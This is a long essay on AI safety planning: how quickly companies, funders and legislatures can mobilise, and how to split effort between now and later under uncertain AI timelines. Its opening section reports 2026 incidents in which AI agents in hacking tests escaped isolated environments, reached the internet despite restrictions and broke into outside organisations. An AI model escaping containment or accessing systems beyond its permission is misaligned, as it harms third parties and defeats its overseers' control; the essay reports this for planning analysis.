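The AI companies gave an unplanned demonstration of their own M in 2026. In July, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published a technical report with dates for most of what happened:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first alert |
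|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff investigate and let the test continue | 0 |
| 5 July | A second alert; OpenAI takes the affected internal service offline | 8 |
| 7 July | The tests resume with new restrictions | 10 |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again by another route | 11 |
| 11–13 July | The main break-in at Hugging Face | 14–16 |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious internal activity | 22 |
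| 20 July | OpenAI connects it with Hugging Face and begins containment | 23 |

OpenAI acted one day after finding the activity on 19 July, but it found the activity eleven days after the agents reached the internet and three weeks after the first alert. In late May, an internal team had already noticed agents communicating and getting online without permission. Axios reported the early signs in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and OpenAI acknowledges that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

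The delay was therefore mostly in interpreting the evidence. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that AI agents had attacked it. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask about the attack, and learned only on the 20th that its own agents were responsible. This delay counts as R in the earlier formula for warning time. A planner who counted all 23 days as M would conclude that the company needed faster shutdown procedures, when it needed people who understood the evidence.

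The first measures were restrictions. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and said it was tightening its controls while it repaired the flaws, although this would slow its research. On 18 August, 29 days after containment began, it announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, so the decision took at most 29 days. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

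Anthropic had a similar problem and noticed it later. On 30 July, about three months or more after the first incident, it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported that it had halted hacking tests run by outsiders and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

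Anthropic could transfer 150 people, equal to a quarter of the technical AI safety field in 2025, without recruiting anybody. The engineers already knew the company's software, so this was the kind of short move that Myers and the pivot-penalty study suggest would go well. The same 150 might not have been able to start useful alignment research within weeks. Moving people also doesn't show that the new work succeeded, and neither company has published a measure of how much safer its systems became as a result.

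OpenAI's next few weeks are a reason for caution, because although the company could stop work within days, two months had not been enough to build containment that held. On 20 September, 62 days after the first containment, another agent got past restrictions on internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that it had shelved a release planned for October.

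These measures also didn't visibly slow the field as a whole. METR's November estimate still put Anthropic's pace well above its historical rate. A transfer of engineers and a few weeks of restrictions clearly don't move the deadline far, though longer pauses might.

### How long laws take

Laws are slower because legislators have to agree on them and the people they regulate then get time to comply. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but most of its duties started later. Its first bans applied from February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models, the type behind chatbots, from August 2025. Stricter rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications, were set to apply in August 2026. In July 2026, a few days before they were due, the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for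 AI built into products that already have safety rules.

The postponement had a practical cause as well as a political one. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards, but the committees writing those standards had missed their deadline. Legislators can set the date when a duty takes effect, but someone still has to write the standards. For the high-risk rules, then, part of the delay looks more like serial depth than mobilisation.

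American states have been faster. New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, was introduced in March 2025. The legislature passed it that June, the governor signed it in December after negotiating changes, and it applies from January 2027. The legislature's version would have taken effect 90 days after signature, which means much of the wait was a choice. California's SB 53, a similar law, took effect just under twelve months after its introduction in January 2025, but almost two years after its sponsor introduced a stronger bill, which the governor vetoed, in February 2024. Under Illinois's SB 315, audits begin only in 2028, more than a year after the end of 2026.

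| Law | Proposed | Applies from | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, first bans | April 2021 | February 2025 | 45 months |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 months |
| EU AI Act, most high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | April 2021 | August 2028 | 87 months |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
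| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |

The table leaves out the many bills that failed, so, like the record of crash programmes, it looks too favourable.

Starting early can help even when the first draft addresses the wrong thing. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained little about general-purpose models, because hardly anyone outside the field was using them. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, European legislators added rules for these models to a bill already halfway through the legislative process. Those rules began to apply 32 months after ChatGPT's release. They would probably have taken longer if the Commission had needed to draft a new bill.

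### What emergency laws can do

Governments sometimes pass laws within three weeks of proposing them. The British government introduced its Coronavirus Act on 19 March 2020, and it became law on 25 March. The US Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to rescue the banks on 20 September 2008, and President Bush signed the law on 3 October, even though the House of Representatives had at first voted it down. Even the EU moved this fast in July 2022, when Russia was cutting off gas supplies. The Commission proposed that member states use 15% less gas, and the rule was in force 20 days later.

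There are good reasons to doubt that AI law could move at that speed. If it could, M for rules would be close to zero and nobody would need to start early. But the vote was the quick part in each of these cases. Britain's ministers already had a draft bill from earlier planning for a flu pandemic, and US Treasury officials had sketched a bank rescue that spring. The EU's gas rule began as a voluntary target and used a treaty power that bypasses the European Parliament.

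How fast a law can work also depends on what it does. Emergency laws mostly spend money, forbid things or give existing officials more power. In a week, a legislature could order AI companies to stop a type of training, and the companies know how to obey, as OpenAI's pauses showed. Creating an inspectorate that understands the models would take longer. The British government announced £100 million for an expert AI taskforce in April 2023. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and published its first test results, on five models, in May 2024. That took 13 months, even with strong support from the prime minister and no need for a new law.

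Acting quickly also has a drawback. The US Treasury got $700 billion to buy bad loans, then decided within two weeks to put money directly into the banks instead. It could do this because Congress had written the law loosely. A hurried AI law would need to be just as loose, and would give officials wide powers over an industry they may not understand.

Treaties take even longer. Countries opened formal talks on the Montreal Protocol in December 1986, signed it the following September and brought it into force in January 1989, 25 months after the talks began. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban most nuclear tests after less than two weeks of talks in Moscow in 1963, but their diplomats had been arguing about a test ban since the 1950s, so the negotiators already knew which questions they could leave out.

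### Putting the pieces together

How a planner combines the M values for different resources depends on which steps can overlap. Suppose a law takes 22 months to apply and requires audits, and training the auditors takes 12 months. If the auditors train while the law is going through, the combined M is 22 months. If nobody will pay for training until the duty exists, it is 34 months. With the 24 months of warning and 12-month chain of steps from the first worked example, the slack is −10 months with early training and −22 months without it. In both cases work has to start before the warning, but paying for training early cuts the shortfall by 12 months without any change to the law.

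A company that needs only to move its own staff has much more slack. If that takes a month, the slack on the same numbers is 24 − 1 − 12 = 11 months. This may be one reason why people inside AI companies and people who work on legislation disagree about how urgent AI safety is.

The table gives a starting value of M for each resource. "Measured" means the dates come from actual cases, often only one or two, so a different emergency could easily fall outside the range.

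| Resource | Mobilisation lag, M | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A company restricting its own tests or training | 1 day to 1 month after discovery | Measured at OpenAI, 2026 |
| A company's engineers, moved to similar work | 2 weeks to 2 months | Guess, informed by Anthropic's transfer |
| Emergency research grants | 2 days to a few weeks | Measured for Covid-19 |
| Ordinary government research grants | 7 to 10 months | Measured at NIH and in Britain |
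| Scientists from other subjects, to first papers | 2 to 4 months | Measured for Covid-19; a guess for AI safety |
| Scientists from other subjects, to reliable results | 6 to 18 months | Guess |
| New AI safety researchers | 7 to 14 months | Programme length measured; usefulness afterwards a guess |
| Experienced mentors and managers | 3 to 6 years | Guess |
| A government team that can test AI models | About 13 months | Measured once, in Britain |
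| An emergency law that uses existing powers | 1 to 3 weeks | Measured for other subjects; a guess for AI |
| An ordinary US state law on AI | 12 to 22 months | Measured in California and New York |
| EU law on AI | 45 to 87 months | Measured or already scheduled |
| A treaty, from the start of formal talks | 2 years or more | Measured for the ozone layer; a guess for AI |

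## Dividing effort between now and later when the date is uncertain

A planner who knew the deadline could use M and S to work out when to start. When the date is uncertain, the same job can have years to spare under one forecast and be too late under another. Work done for an early date may turn out to be premature, and money saved for a late date may still be unspent when AI arrives. The planner therefore has to choose how much to do now, how much to save, and which dates to prepare for.

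### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the choice between developing a wild valley and leaving it alone. Building a dam there can't be undone, but it can be put off until next year. They showed that anyone who expects to learn more about the valley should be less willing to build than the expected costs and benefits alone would suggest. Economists call the extra value of keeping a choice open *option value*.

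Delaying safety research can have option value too. Suppose future AI will have one of two designs, each equally likely, and a team's research is worth 100 if it fits the design and nothing if it doesn't. A team that picks a design today can expect to produce research worth 50. If everyone will know the design in two years, a team that waits until then can produce research worth 100.

But AI may arrive before the waiting team can finish. If the chance of that is q, waiting is worth 100 × (1 − q), so picking a design today is better than waiting if q is above 50%. The team could also do work that is useful under either design, such as training people. If that work is worth 60, it beats picking a design today, and it beats waiting if q is above 40%.

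AI safety differs from the valley because waiting is irreversible too. A field that waits until 2030 can't go back and start in 2026. Developers face a choice much like the one about the dam. It may be impossible to undo the release of a system that escapes control, so option value gives them a reason to hold back.

### Hanson's case for leaving it until later

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued for years that most work on AI risk is premature. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, he agreed that AI would eventually deserve a good deal of effort. He thought 2019 was probably too early, because people would understand the problem better later and would have more resources to use on it if they saved them until then.

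Hanson argued that people in the year 1000 wouldn't have known enough to do anything useful about nuclear war or social media addiction, and that founding a field of nuclear studies then would have been absurd. He said people should build a field just before they need it, so anyone who wants to build one now has to show that it will be needed in about the time it takes to build. He also worried that too many early warnings would lead the public to dismiss later ones as scaremongering.

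He accepted an exception if AI might arrive all at once, with no chance to influence it afterwards, because people would then have to work on it beforehand. Even if the average wait were two centuries, the chance of it arriving would be about half a percent each year, which he considered high enough to act on.

But Hanson expected progress to come from many small advances, as it has in most technologies. For example, the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly, and a few famous papers account for only a small part of all academic citations. He thought that if AI researchers had needed seventy years to get halfway, they were unlikely to cover the other half in the next five. He put human-level AI at least a century away and expected clear signs of trouble before it was too late to respond.

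Hanson's estimate of the date has held up poorly. He said in 2019 that he would be very surprised to hear a researcher with broad experience of AI say that the field was almost there. By 2026 some experts thought AGI had already arrived, and even Erdil's late median was 2045. Hanson's rule about building a field just before people need it is still sensible, but if experienced mentors take three to six years to develop and the deadline may fall in the 2030s, the rule now favors building the field immediately. Researchers also have real systems to study, which Hanson thought useful work on future problems usually required.

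Hanson (2022), in *Why not wait on AI risk?*, asked readers to show him what he was missing, but he doesn't seem to have been persuaded at the time. In a later post, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes and disputes, he still expected the great economic transition "sometime in the next few centuries" and thought it would last roughly a decade.

The length of the transition may matter more than its date. If the transition took ten years and everyone accepted the need to act as soon as it began, an EU law that took 79 months could be followed by a year of testing, with 29 months to spare. If the transition took a year or less, as Cotra fears, neither the law nor the testing would be finished in time unless people had started work on them before the transition began.

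### Control is easiest before anyone sees the need

David Collingridge described the opposite problem, now called the *Collingridge dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Collingridge gave an example of how poor early foresight can be. In the first decade of the twentieth century, a British royal commission on the motor car decided that the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. A government that had acted firmly on that finding would have got better roads but done nothing about exhaust fumes or traffic.

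Delay made leaded petrol more expensive to ban. Oil companies began selling it in 1923, and by 1925 American health experts were warning that lead from exhausts would poison the public. Banning it then would have been fairly cheap, but manufacturers spent decades designing engines and fuels around it, and the United States did not ban it completely for road vehicles until 1996.

People who work on AI safety may be losing influence in a similar way. Forethought points out that many of them work for or alongside the leading AI companies, so a new idea can quickly reach the people who decide. They would probably have less access if a government took over the leading project, and less still if the leading developers were Chinese. Hanson's argument accounts for what people will learn by waiting, but not for this loss of influence.

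Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. For example, a law that expires after three years unless the legislature renews it does relatively little harm if the worry behind it turns out to be unfounded. If the worry proves justified, the officials and reporting rules are already in place.

### Ord's division of labour

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord suggests that the best time to do safety work depends on the kind of work. He begins with someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. That person might later learn that another risk was more urgent, that a different part of the AI problem mattered more, that policy work would have achieved more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Because these things are hard to foresee, Ord thought specific research done in 2014 might easily have less than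 a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

Other work is worth more when people do it early. *Course setting* means checking whether a field is heading in the wrong direction and correcting it if so. A movement that trains specialists when it needs generalists loses more the longer it continues. *Self-improvement* means gaining lasting skills or influence, so someone who is going to get a degree should do so at the start of their career.

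*Growth* means using labour now to get more labour later. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting can increase labour much faster, and Ord thought an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of work. He warned that growth levels off once the most interested people have joined, and that a movement growing too quickly may lose its original values or collapse.

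Serial depth was his last reason to start early, and the one he was least sure of. Examples from business suggested that it required a head start of a couple of years at most. He couldn't tell whether the need for a head start outweighed the risk of working on the wrong problem.

Ord concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and do most of the direct research later. He made exceptions for direct research that helps the other work, such as by showing whether a risk is credible or by winning academic respect. A reader commented that a field needs some research under way in order to recruit well, because people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about it.

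This advice depended on having a lot of time. Surveys of AI experts gave median dates of 2040 and 2050 for human-level AI, so Ord assumed that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. A field that grew by 21% a year, the recent rate for technical AI safety, would be about 300 times as large after 30 years, if it could keep growing that long. It would be less than 1.5 times as large after two years, and only about ten times as large by 2038, Ord's current median for transformative AI.

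Less time therefore strengthens the case for direct research over growth. Direct research is also less likely to be misdirected, because the systems that matter may resemble the ones people can already study. Ord allowed a couple of years for serial depth, which made little difference when he had thirty years but would take up most of the time before a deadline in 2028 or 2029.

### How long it pays to save

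A simple calculation combines Ord's growth and nearsightedness with the risk that the deadline comes first. Suppose a fund earns 7% a year, and a year of learning makes the research it pays for 10% more useful. If h is the chance that the deadline arrives during the year, waiting multiplies the expected value of the money by

1.07 × 1.10 × (1 − h)

This equals 1 when h is about 15%. The fund should save for another year if h is lower and spend now if h is higher.

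On Ord's forecast, h averages about 4% over the next five years, so the fund should keep most of its money. On Kokotajlo's March forecast, h averages at least 13%, so saving and spending are about equally good. On the November forecast from Lifland and colleagues, the deadline may be little more than a year away, so the fund should spend as fast as it can find good projects.

Recruiting is worth continuing for longer. If time spent recruiting grows in value by 21% a year instead of 7%, the break-even point rises to about 25% a year. But someone recruited two years before the deadline spends much of the first year training.

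This calculation leaves out how much other people will do. It also assumes the last dollar a fund spends in a year is as useful as the first, which is rarely true.

### Cotton-Barratt's comparison of early and late arrival

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) asked whether safety work should focus on AI that arrives within 20 years or AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. Nearly everyone he knew thought the later period much more likely, but he suspected that early arrival still deserved more attention than it got.

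His model starts from the fact that nobody knows how hard the problem is. Suppose it could take anywhere from 10 to 10 million researcher-years, with the same chance for each of the six tenfold steps in that range. A field that goes from 100 to 1,000 researcher-years raises its chance of success by one-sixth, and so does one that goes from 1,000 to 10,000. But the second increase takes ten times as much extra work, so each extra year adds only a tenth as much to the chance of success.

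In general, the chance of success then rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the total work, r, and one more unit of work adds an amount proportional to 1/r. Cotton-Barratt multiplied this by n, the relevance of work done today, and by p, the probability of that arrival date. The value of work aimed at early arrival, relative to work aimed at late arrival, is therefore

(p early ÷ p late) × (n early ÷ n late) × (r late ÷ r early)

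He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate each ratio. By their median answers, early arrival was only 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, but today's work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it. If AI came late, ten times as much work would have gone into the problem by then. Multiplying the three gives

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

An extra year of research aimed at early arrival was therefore worth about three times as much as a year aimed at late arrival, even though late arrival was more than four times as likely.

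This calculation assumes that extra work today has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite extreme, in which all work attracts more work and the field grows exponentially. Anyone who raises the total done so far by 1% then keeps it 1% higher for good. On the logarithmic rule, that adds the same amount to the chance of success whenever AI arrives, so the future total no longer matters. What matters is how much work people have already done, because one extra year is a larger percentage of a small total. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues thought that about three times as much past work had gone into late arrival, so

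0.22 × 3 = 0.66

On this version, work aimed at late arrival was about half as valuable again as work aimed at early arrival.

Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two. He concluded that neither kind of work was vastly better than the other, and that people preparing for late arrival should concentrate on attracting others. He only weakly favoured more work on early arrival. His colleagues' answers varied so widely that the first calculation gives anything from 0.12, using all the lowest answers, to 153, using all the highest.

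The result also depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. If the value of extra work fell with the square root of the total instead, the factor of 10 would become about 3.2 and the answer would be roughly 1, meaning no preference either way. If extra work never lost value, the answer would be 0.33. Cotton-Barratt warned that a different rule for diminishing returns could substantially change his conclusions.

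Two readers argued about a similar point in the comments on Ord's essay. One said that an early researcher does a larger share of the total work if AI comes soon. The other replied that whoever does the easy work first leaves the hard work to everyone else, so nothing is gained. For any single arrival date, Cotton-Barratt's formula supports the reply, because an extra year of work counts the same whether someone does it first or last. Preparing for early arrival is beneficial because people will have done less work in total by then.

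### The same model with newer numbers

The forecasts have changed so much since 2015 that Cotton-Barratt's 20-year boundary is no longer very useful. The table below redefines "soon" as within five years and "later" as the fifteen years after that. The new inputs are illustrative, and some are guesses.

Ord's forecast gives early arrival about a 20% chance. The table assumes a 40% chance of late arrival, which fits his median of 2038. For Kokotajlo's March forecast, it uses 50% for early arrival and 35% for late. The midpoints of the two periods are ten years apart, and a field that keeps growing by 21% a year will have done about 6.7 times as much total work by the later midpoint as by the earlier one. Relevance stays at 1.5. Because much safety research now uses existing models, the table also assumes that twice as much past work suits early arrival as late arrival.

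| Inputs | Early relative to late, if work doesn't attract more work | Early relative to late, if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt's medians, 2015 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Based on Ord's forecast, 2026 | 5.0 | 0.25 |
| Based on Kokotajlo's forecast, March 2026 | 14 | 0.71 |

With these inputs, the answers depend more on the kind of work a person does than on whose forecast they use. Switching from Ord's forecast to Kokotajlo's changes the answers by a factor of about 3, while switching from direct research to work that mainly attracts others changes them by a factor of 20. Under either forecast, a researcher would prepare for early arrival and a recruiter would prepare for late arrival.

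The advice to recruiters depends heavily on the guess about past work. If three times as much had gone into preparing for late arrival, as Cotton-Barratt's colleagues thought in 2015, the last column would be 1.5 and 4.3 for the two newer forecasts. Recruiters should then prepare for early arrival as well.

The advice to researchers could change if AI systems do most safety research in the last year before the deadline. The total amount of research might then be about the same whether AI arrived early or late. On Ord's forecast, the value of direct work aimed at early arrival would then fall from 5.0 to 0.75 times that of work aimed at late arrival.

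### How fast a fund should spend

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a more detailed model for donors, in which a single fund controls all the money for reducing AI risk. Each year the fund can buy research, buy influence over AI developers, or save. Savings earn interest, while research slowly goes out of date and influence fades with a half-life of about 2.8 years. Together, research and influence determine how well prepared people are when AGI arrives.

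The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly when people are badly prepared, then steeply, then slowly again. Cook and Corlouer used a computer to look for the spending plan with the highest overall chance of success, averaged over the possible arrival dates. The table gives the average share of its money that the fund should spend each year until 2030:

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
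|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Funders were then spending an estimated 3% a year at most. Compared with spending 4% a year forever, the best plan raised the chance of success by 39% in the medium case with AGI arriving around 2030, but by less than 2% in the hard case with AGI arriving around 2050. Spending too slowly therefore reduces the chance of success most when AGI comes soon.

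The hard cases have the widest range because the curve is S-shaped. If AGI comes around 2030, the fund has no later chance, so it should spend quickly. If AGI comes around 2050, spending a little more now achieves little because the fund is still on the flat part of the curve, and it does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part.

A late rush does badly in this model. Research grows with annual spending raised to the power 0.3, so doubling the budget produces only 23% more research. To do ten years' research in two, the fund would have to spend more than 200 times as much each year. The λ formula for adding researchers has the same form, and 0.3 is near the bottom of the plausible range for λ.

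Cook and Corlouer also tested two cases in which the difficulty of research changes as knowledge builds up. In the parallel case, research becomes easier because early results break the problem into parts that many people can tackle at once. In the serial case, it becomes harder because progress comes to depend on a few problems that only a few people can solve. Both cases favoured spending sooner than the standard case, in which the cost of research doesn't change. The parallel result makes sense, because early research makes later research cheaper. Cook and Corlouer found the serial result surprising and left it for later work. Neither case sets a minimum time for a chain of steps, so the model probably understates the need for an early start where S is long.

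Their figures depend on guesses for the model's adjustable inputs. There are about 40, and Cook spent at least five minutes thinking about each one, "sometimes no more". When he later ran the model with ranges instead of single guesses for nearly all the inputs, the best fixed rate was 4–6% a year. If the fund could change its rate once, in 2030, the best plan was about 8% before then and 6% afterwards. He used few samples, but these rates are a better guide than 35% for a donor who is unsure about the date and the difficulty.

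Cook and Corlouer's alternative model comes close to Ord's advice. It separates things that grow, such as skills, people and trust, from direct work that soon goes out of date. When the median date for AGI was 2040 or 2050, the best plan used up no more than about 3% of the growing resources a year early on and saved most of them for when AGI was likely to appear. With a median of 2030, it used 5–10% a year.

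### What an alarm would change

The main results assume no warning. Cook and Corlouer also tried an alarm that gives the fund AGI's exact arrival date. If the alarm came six months ahead and the fund could spend 10% of its money in that time, the overall chance of success rose by 36%, for example from 30% to 41%. With a year's notice and 20% of the money, it rose by 56%. Because notice and money increased together, these results don't show how much of the larger gain comes from the extra six months.

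In both cases, the best plan for a donor who could rely on an alarm was to spend more before it sounded. A likely reason is that late work builds on early work. Cook and Corlouer assumed that doubling earlier research would make research during the alarm 23% more productive, while doubling the money would make it only about 3.5% more productive. Work in the last six months would depend on a few experts inside an AI company, who would need earlier results to build on.

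The sizes of these gains are unreliable. Philip Trammell, the economist who proposed a ceiling on useful research labour, noticed that the relative value of spending before and after the alarm depended on the unit of money. The model raises research spending to the power 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it. If the fund spends $100 million a year and counts in millions, the results are 4.0 and 1.3, so early spending looks about three times as productive. If it counts in billions, they are 0.5 and 0.9, so late spending looks almost twice as productive. Cook replied that the main results include no alarm, and that counting in millions keeps the effect in the right direction. Trammell thought the model was broadly on the right track but had mistakes large enough to make its numbers unreliable.

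### One funder among many

Trammell had a more basic objection to the idea of a single fund. A donor who controls only part of the money has to consider what the others will do. Suppose the best total for this year is $200 million and other donors plan to give $150 million. A new donor should then give $50 million, however rich it is. But if the others respond by cutting their gifts to $100 million, the total stays at $150 million. This makes the problem a game, and Trammell's own simple model of such a game had led him to different conclusions.

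Cook answered that people who fund AI safety mostly share a goal, so treating them as one fund was close enough. Trammell conceded that this might be true. It is probably less true now that AI companies do so much of the work themselves. Anthropic, for example, could transfer its 150 engineers without asking any donor. Cook and Corlouer thought their model's biggest weakness was that it omitted research by people the fund doesn't pay.

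Other donors' savings can also disappear. In October 2022 Cook and Corlouer estimated that at least $4 billion was available for AI risk, based on 15% of the wealth of donors in the effective altruism movement. More than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the next month. 15% of the remaining wealth would be about $2.3 billion. Philanthropists spent $110–130 million on AI safety in 2024, about 5% of that. This rate is at the bottom of Cook and Corlouer's range, but it rose because the savings shrank. In dollars, 2024 spending was close to their 2022 maximum of $120 million (3% of $4 billion).

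Donors who hold shares in AI companies may now have far more money. Forethought expects money to be plentiful if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, and doubts that funders could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in time. If $20 billion were available, 2024's spending would be only 0.6% of it. The break-even calculation would then favor spending quickly if the deadline is near, but the field might not have enough mentors and managers to use the money. These donors could pay to train more of them now.

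### Who should prepare for which date

In a January 2026 Forethought note, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill argued that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the world that follows is a good one, and that how good it is may depend on when AI arrives. Cotton-Barratt had left this out. They compared full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They thought very early arrival made it more likely that a few people would seize power, while late arrival gave authoritarian governments more influence.

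A safe transition in 2035 would lead to a future worth 29% more than one in 2027 by Taylor's estimates, and 54% more by MacAskill's. A researcher who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. They thought that people who already know the field and can start at once could probably do this. Funders should aim closer to 2035, because money takes time to become useful work, and resources that grow by 10–25% a year would be two to six times as large by then. Taylor and MacAskill tentatively suggested that people trying to improve the world after a safe transition, for example by preventing coups that use AI, aim for 2045.

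These numbers are very uncertain. Taylor and MacAskill wrote that they might have put the dates in the opposite order if they had made the estimates on a different day. The difference between researchers and funders has a firmer basis, because people need time to build organisations and train staff however valuable the future is.

In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney applies the same idea to careers. Two people can agree on the forecast and still prepare for different dates. Someone who works at a leading AI company or holds a key government post should concentrate on very early arrival, because few others could do anything about it in time. A high-school student can do little before 2028 and should prepare for later dates.

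Some preparation is still useful if the date is wrong. Taylor and MacAskill note that people who come together to prepare for AI arriving early can move to other problems if it takes longer. But a network built slowly for 2045 would be much less help in 2028, when most of its members might still be students.

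## Whether alignment research can be left until late and done by AI systems

Saving effort for later makes sense only if people can still use it when the deadline is close. In alignment research, most of the late effort would probably come from AI systems, and a company can run hundreds of thousands of copies of one system. The copies would help greatly with work that can be split up and done in parallel, but much less with work that takes many steps, each depending on the last.

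### An example with a 25-year chain

In 2022 Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, gave an example of how a rush could fail. In his example, aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four chains of work, each of which takes 25 years no matter how many people help.

In the test's terms, S is 25 years. Forty people could finish everything in that time, with four working on the chains and 36 on the rest, but even forty thousand people could not finish sooner.

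If AGI is 26 years away and the chains of sequential work take 25, the field has a year to spare. Suppose some researchers complete all 900 person-years of the divisible work, which is 90% of the total, but bring AGI two years closer in the process. That leaves 24 years for the 25-year chains, so AGI arrives before anyone knows how to align it.

Soares was answering researchers who admitted that their work made AI more capable but said it helped alignment more. He thought they were using up scarce years to do work that a larger field could have done later.

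Soares placed most research on the behaviour of existing systems near the divisible end, because many people can observe a model at once. He placed work that needs the right concepts, such as a theory of how minds pursue goals, near the other end. He thinks fields often build on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation, trained in the old ideas but less attached to them, finds better ones. In quantum physics, one of his examples, Max Planck proposed in 1900 that energy comes in packets, but physicists did not build a consistent theory around the idea until 1925. Werner Heisenberg, who made the breakthrough, was born after Planck announced it. If alignment needs three such changes of concepts, Soares considers even 25 years fast.

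### What the example proves and what it assumes

The example shows that a field can do nearly all its work and still fail, because extra person-years can't replace missing calendar years. But the example assumes the length of the chains, and Soares said his real picture was more complicated. If the chains took 15 years, the field could lose two years and still have nine to spare.

The history of quantum physics is weak evidence for the figure of 25. Few people worked on the field at first, and a world war interrupted them, so it could have developed faster. At the other extreme, Ord's examples from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most. Nobody has measured the length of the chain for alignment, and it is hard to see how anyone could before reaching its end.

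Soares's example also treats an unfinished chain as worthless. Developers might still learn from a half-finished theory which training methods to avoid, and that would lower the risk even if it didn't remove it.

His 26 years now look optimistic too. Even Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work, 2045, is only 19 years away. If the chains take 25 years and nobody is far along them, starting today is too late, and the example becomes an argument for delaying AGI. It supports an early start only if the chains are too long to finish in a late rush but short enough to finish if work starts now. With Ord's median of 2038, they could take at most about 12 years.

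### Whether alignment researchers "stack"

In 2023 Soares added that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". Researchers stack if a team four times as large finishes in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each new person with the vision to open up a promising direction opens up a different one. He thought the research programmes of Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, for example, did little to speed each other up.

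In the λ formula, this means λ is close to zero for any single line of research. Recruiting can still help by adding lines. If each has an independent 5% chance of solving the problem, there is a 64% chance that at least one of twenty succeeds. But adding lines doesn't make any of them finish sooner, so recruiting twenty visionaries a year before the deadline would achieve little if each needs a decade.

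This was one person's impression of a small field that had few agreed methods. Fields often start that way, and their work becomes easier to divide once people agree on what to measure.

### Replies to Soares

Christiano co-invented the technique of training AI systems on human feedback and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. He doubts that safety work is harder to split into parts that can be done at the same time than AI research in general. If he is right, anything that lets developers work faster, including AI labour, lets safety researchers speed up about as much.

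Using AI to speed up alignment research would help, but less than it first appears. Suppose AI makes everything in Soares's example ten times as fast. AGI then arrives after 2.6 years instead of 26, and the chains of alignment work finish after 2.5 years instead of 25. Alignment still comes first, but its lead shrinks from a year to about five weeks, and the people who have to read the results, argue about them and decide what to do have not become ten times as fast.

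A reader of Soares's 2022 post asked whether building AGI also requires long chains of steps that must be done in order. If it does, a safety researcher whose work also improves AI in small ways, of the kind that can be divided among many people, hardly brings AGI closer. The reader guessed that Soares would expect few such chains, since developers may be able to reach AGI by enlarging and adjusting existing systems. Soares's warning about lost years is much stronger if only alignment has long chains.

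Another reader noticed that Soares's examples all came from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering speeds up greatly in wartime. A defender answered that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle. Once somebody does, many engineers could work on it at once. Covid-19 vaccines followed this order, with decades of slow research before the eleven-month rush.

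Other critics say that early theory is worth less than studying the dangerous systems themselves, because some research is impossible on weaker ones. One commenter pointed out that people can't make much sense of what a small network has learned from handwritten digits, but can interpret most of what a larger one has learned from photographs. Better researchers may also join once they can see a misaligned system, and companies will have more reason to pay them.

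Soares answered that little time would be left by then. Several companies would make the same discoveries, secrets would leak, and excited people would convince themselves that it was fine to continue. One of his readers thought that doubling the time between understanding the basic shape of AGI and reaching superintelligence could be worth 0.5–1% of the whole future. Another expected there to be no such time, because people would build superintelligence before they understood what it was made of.

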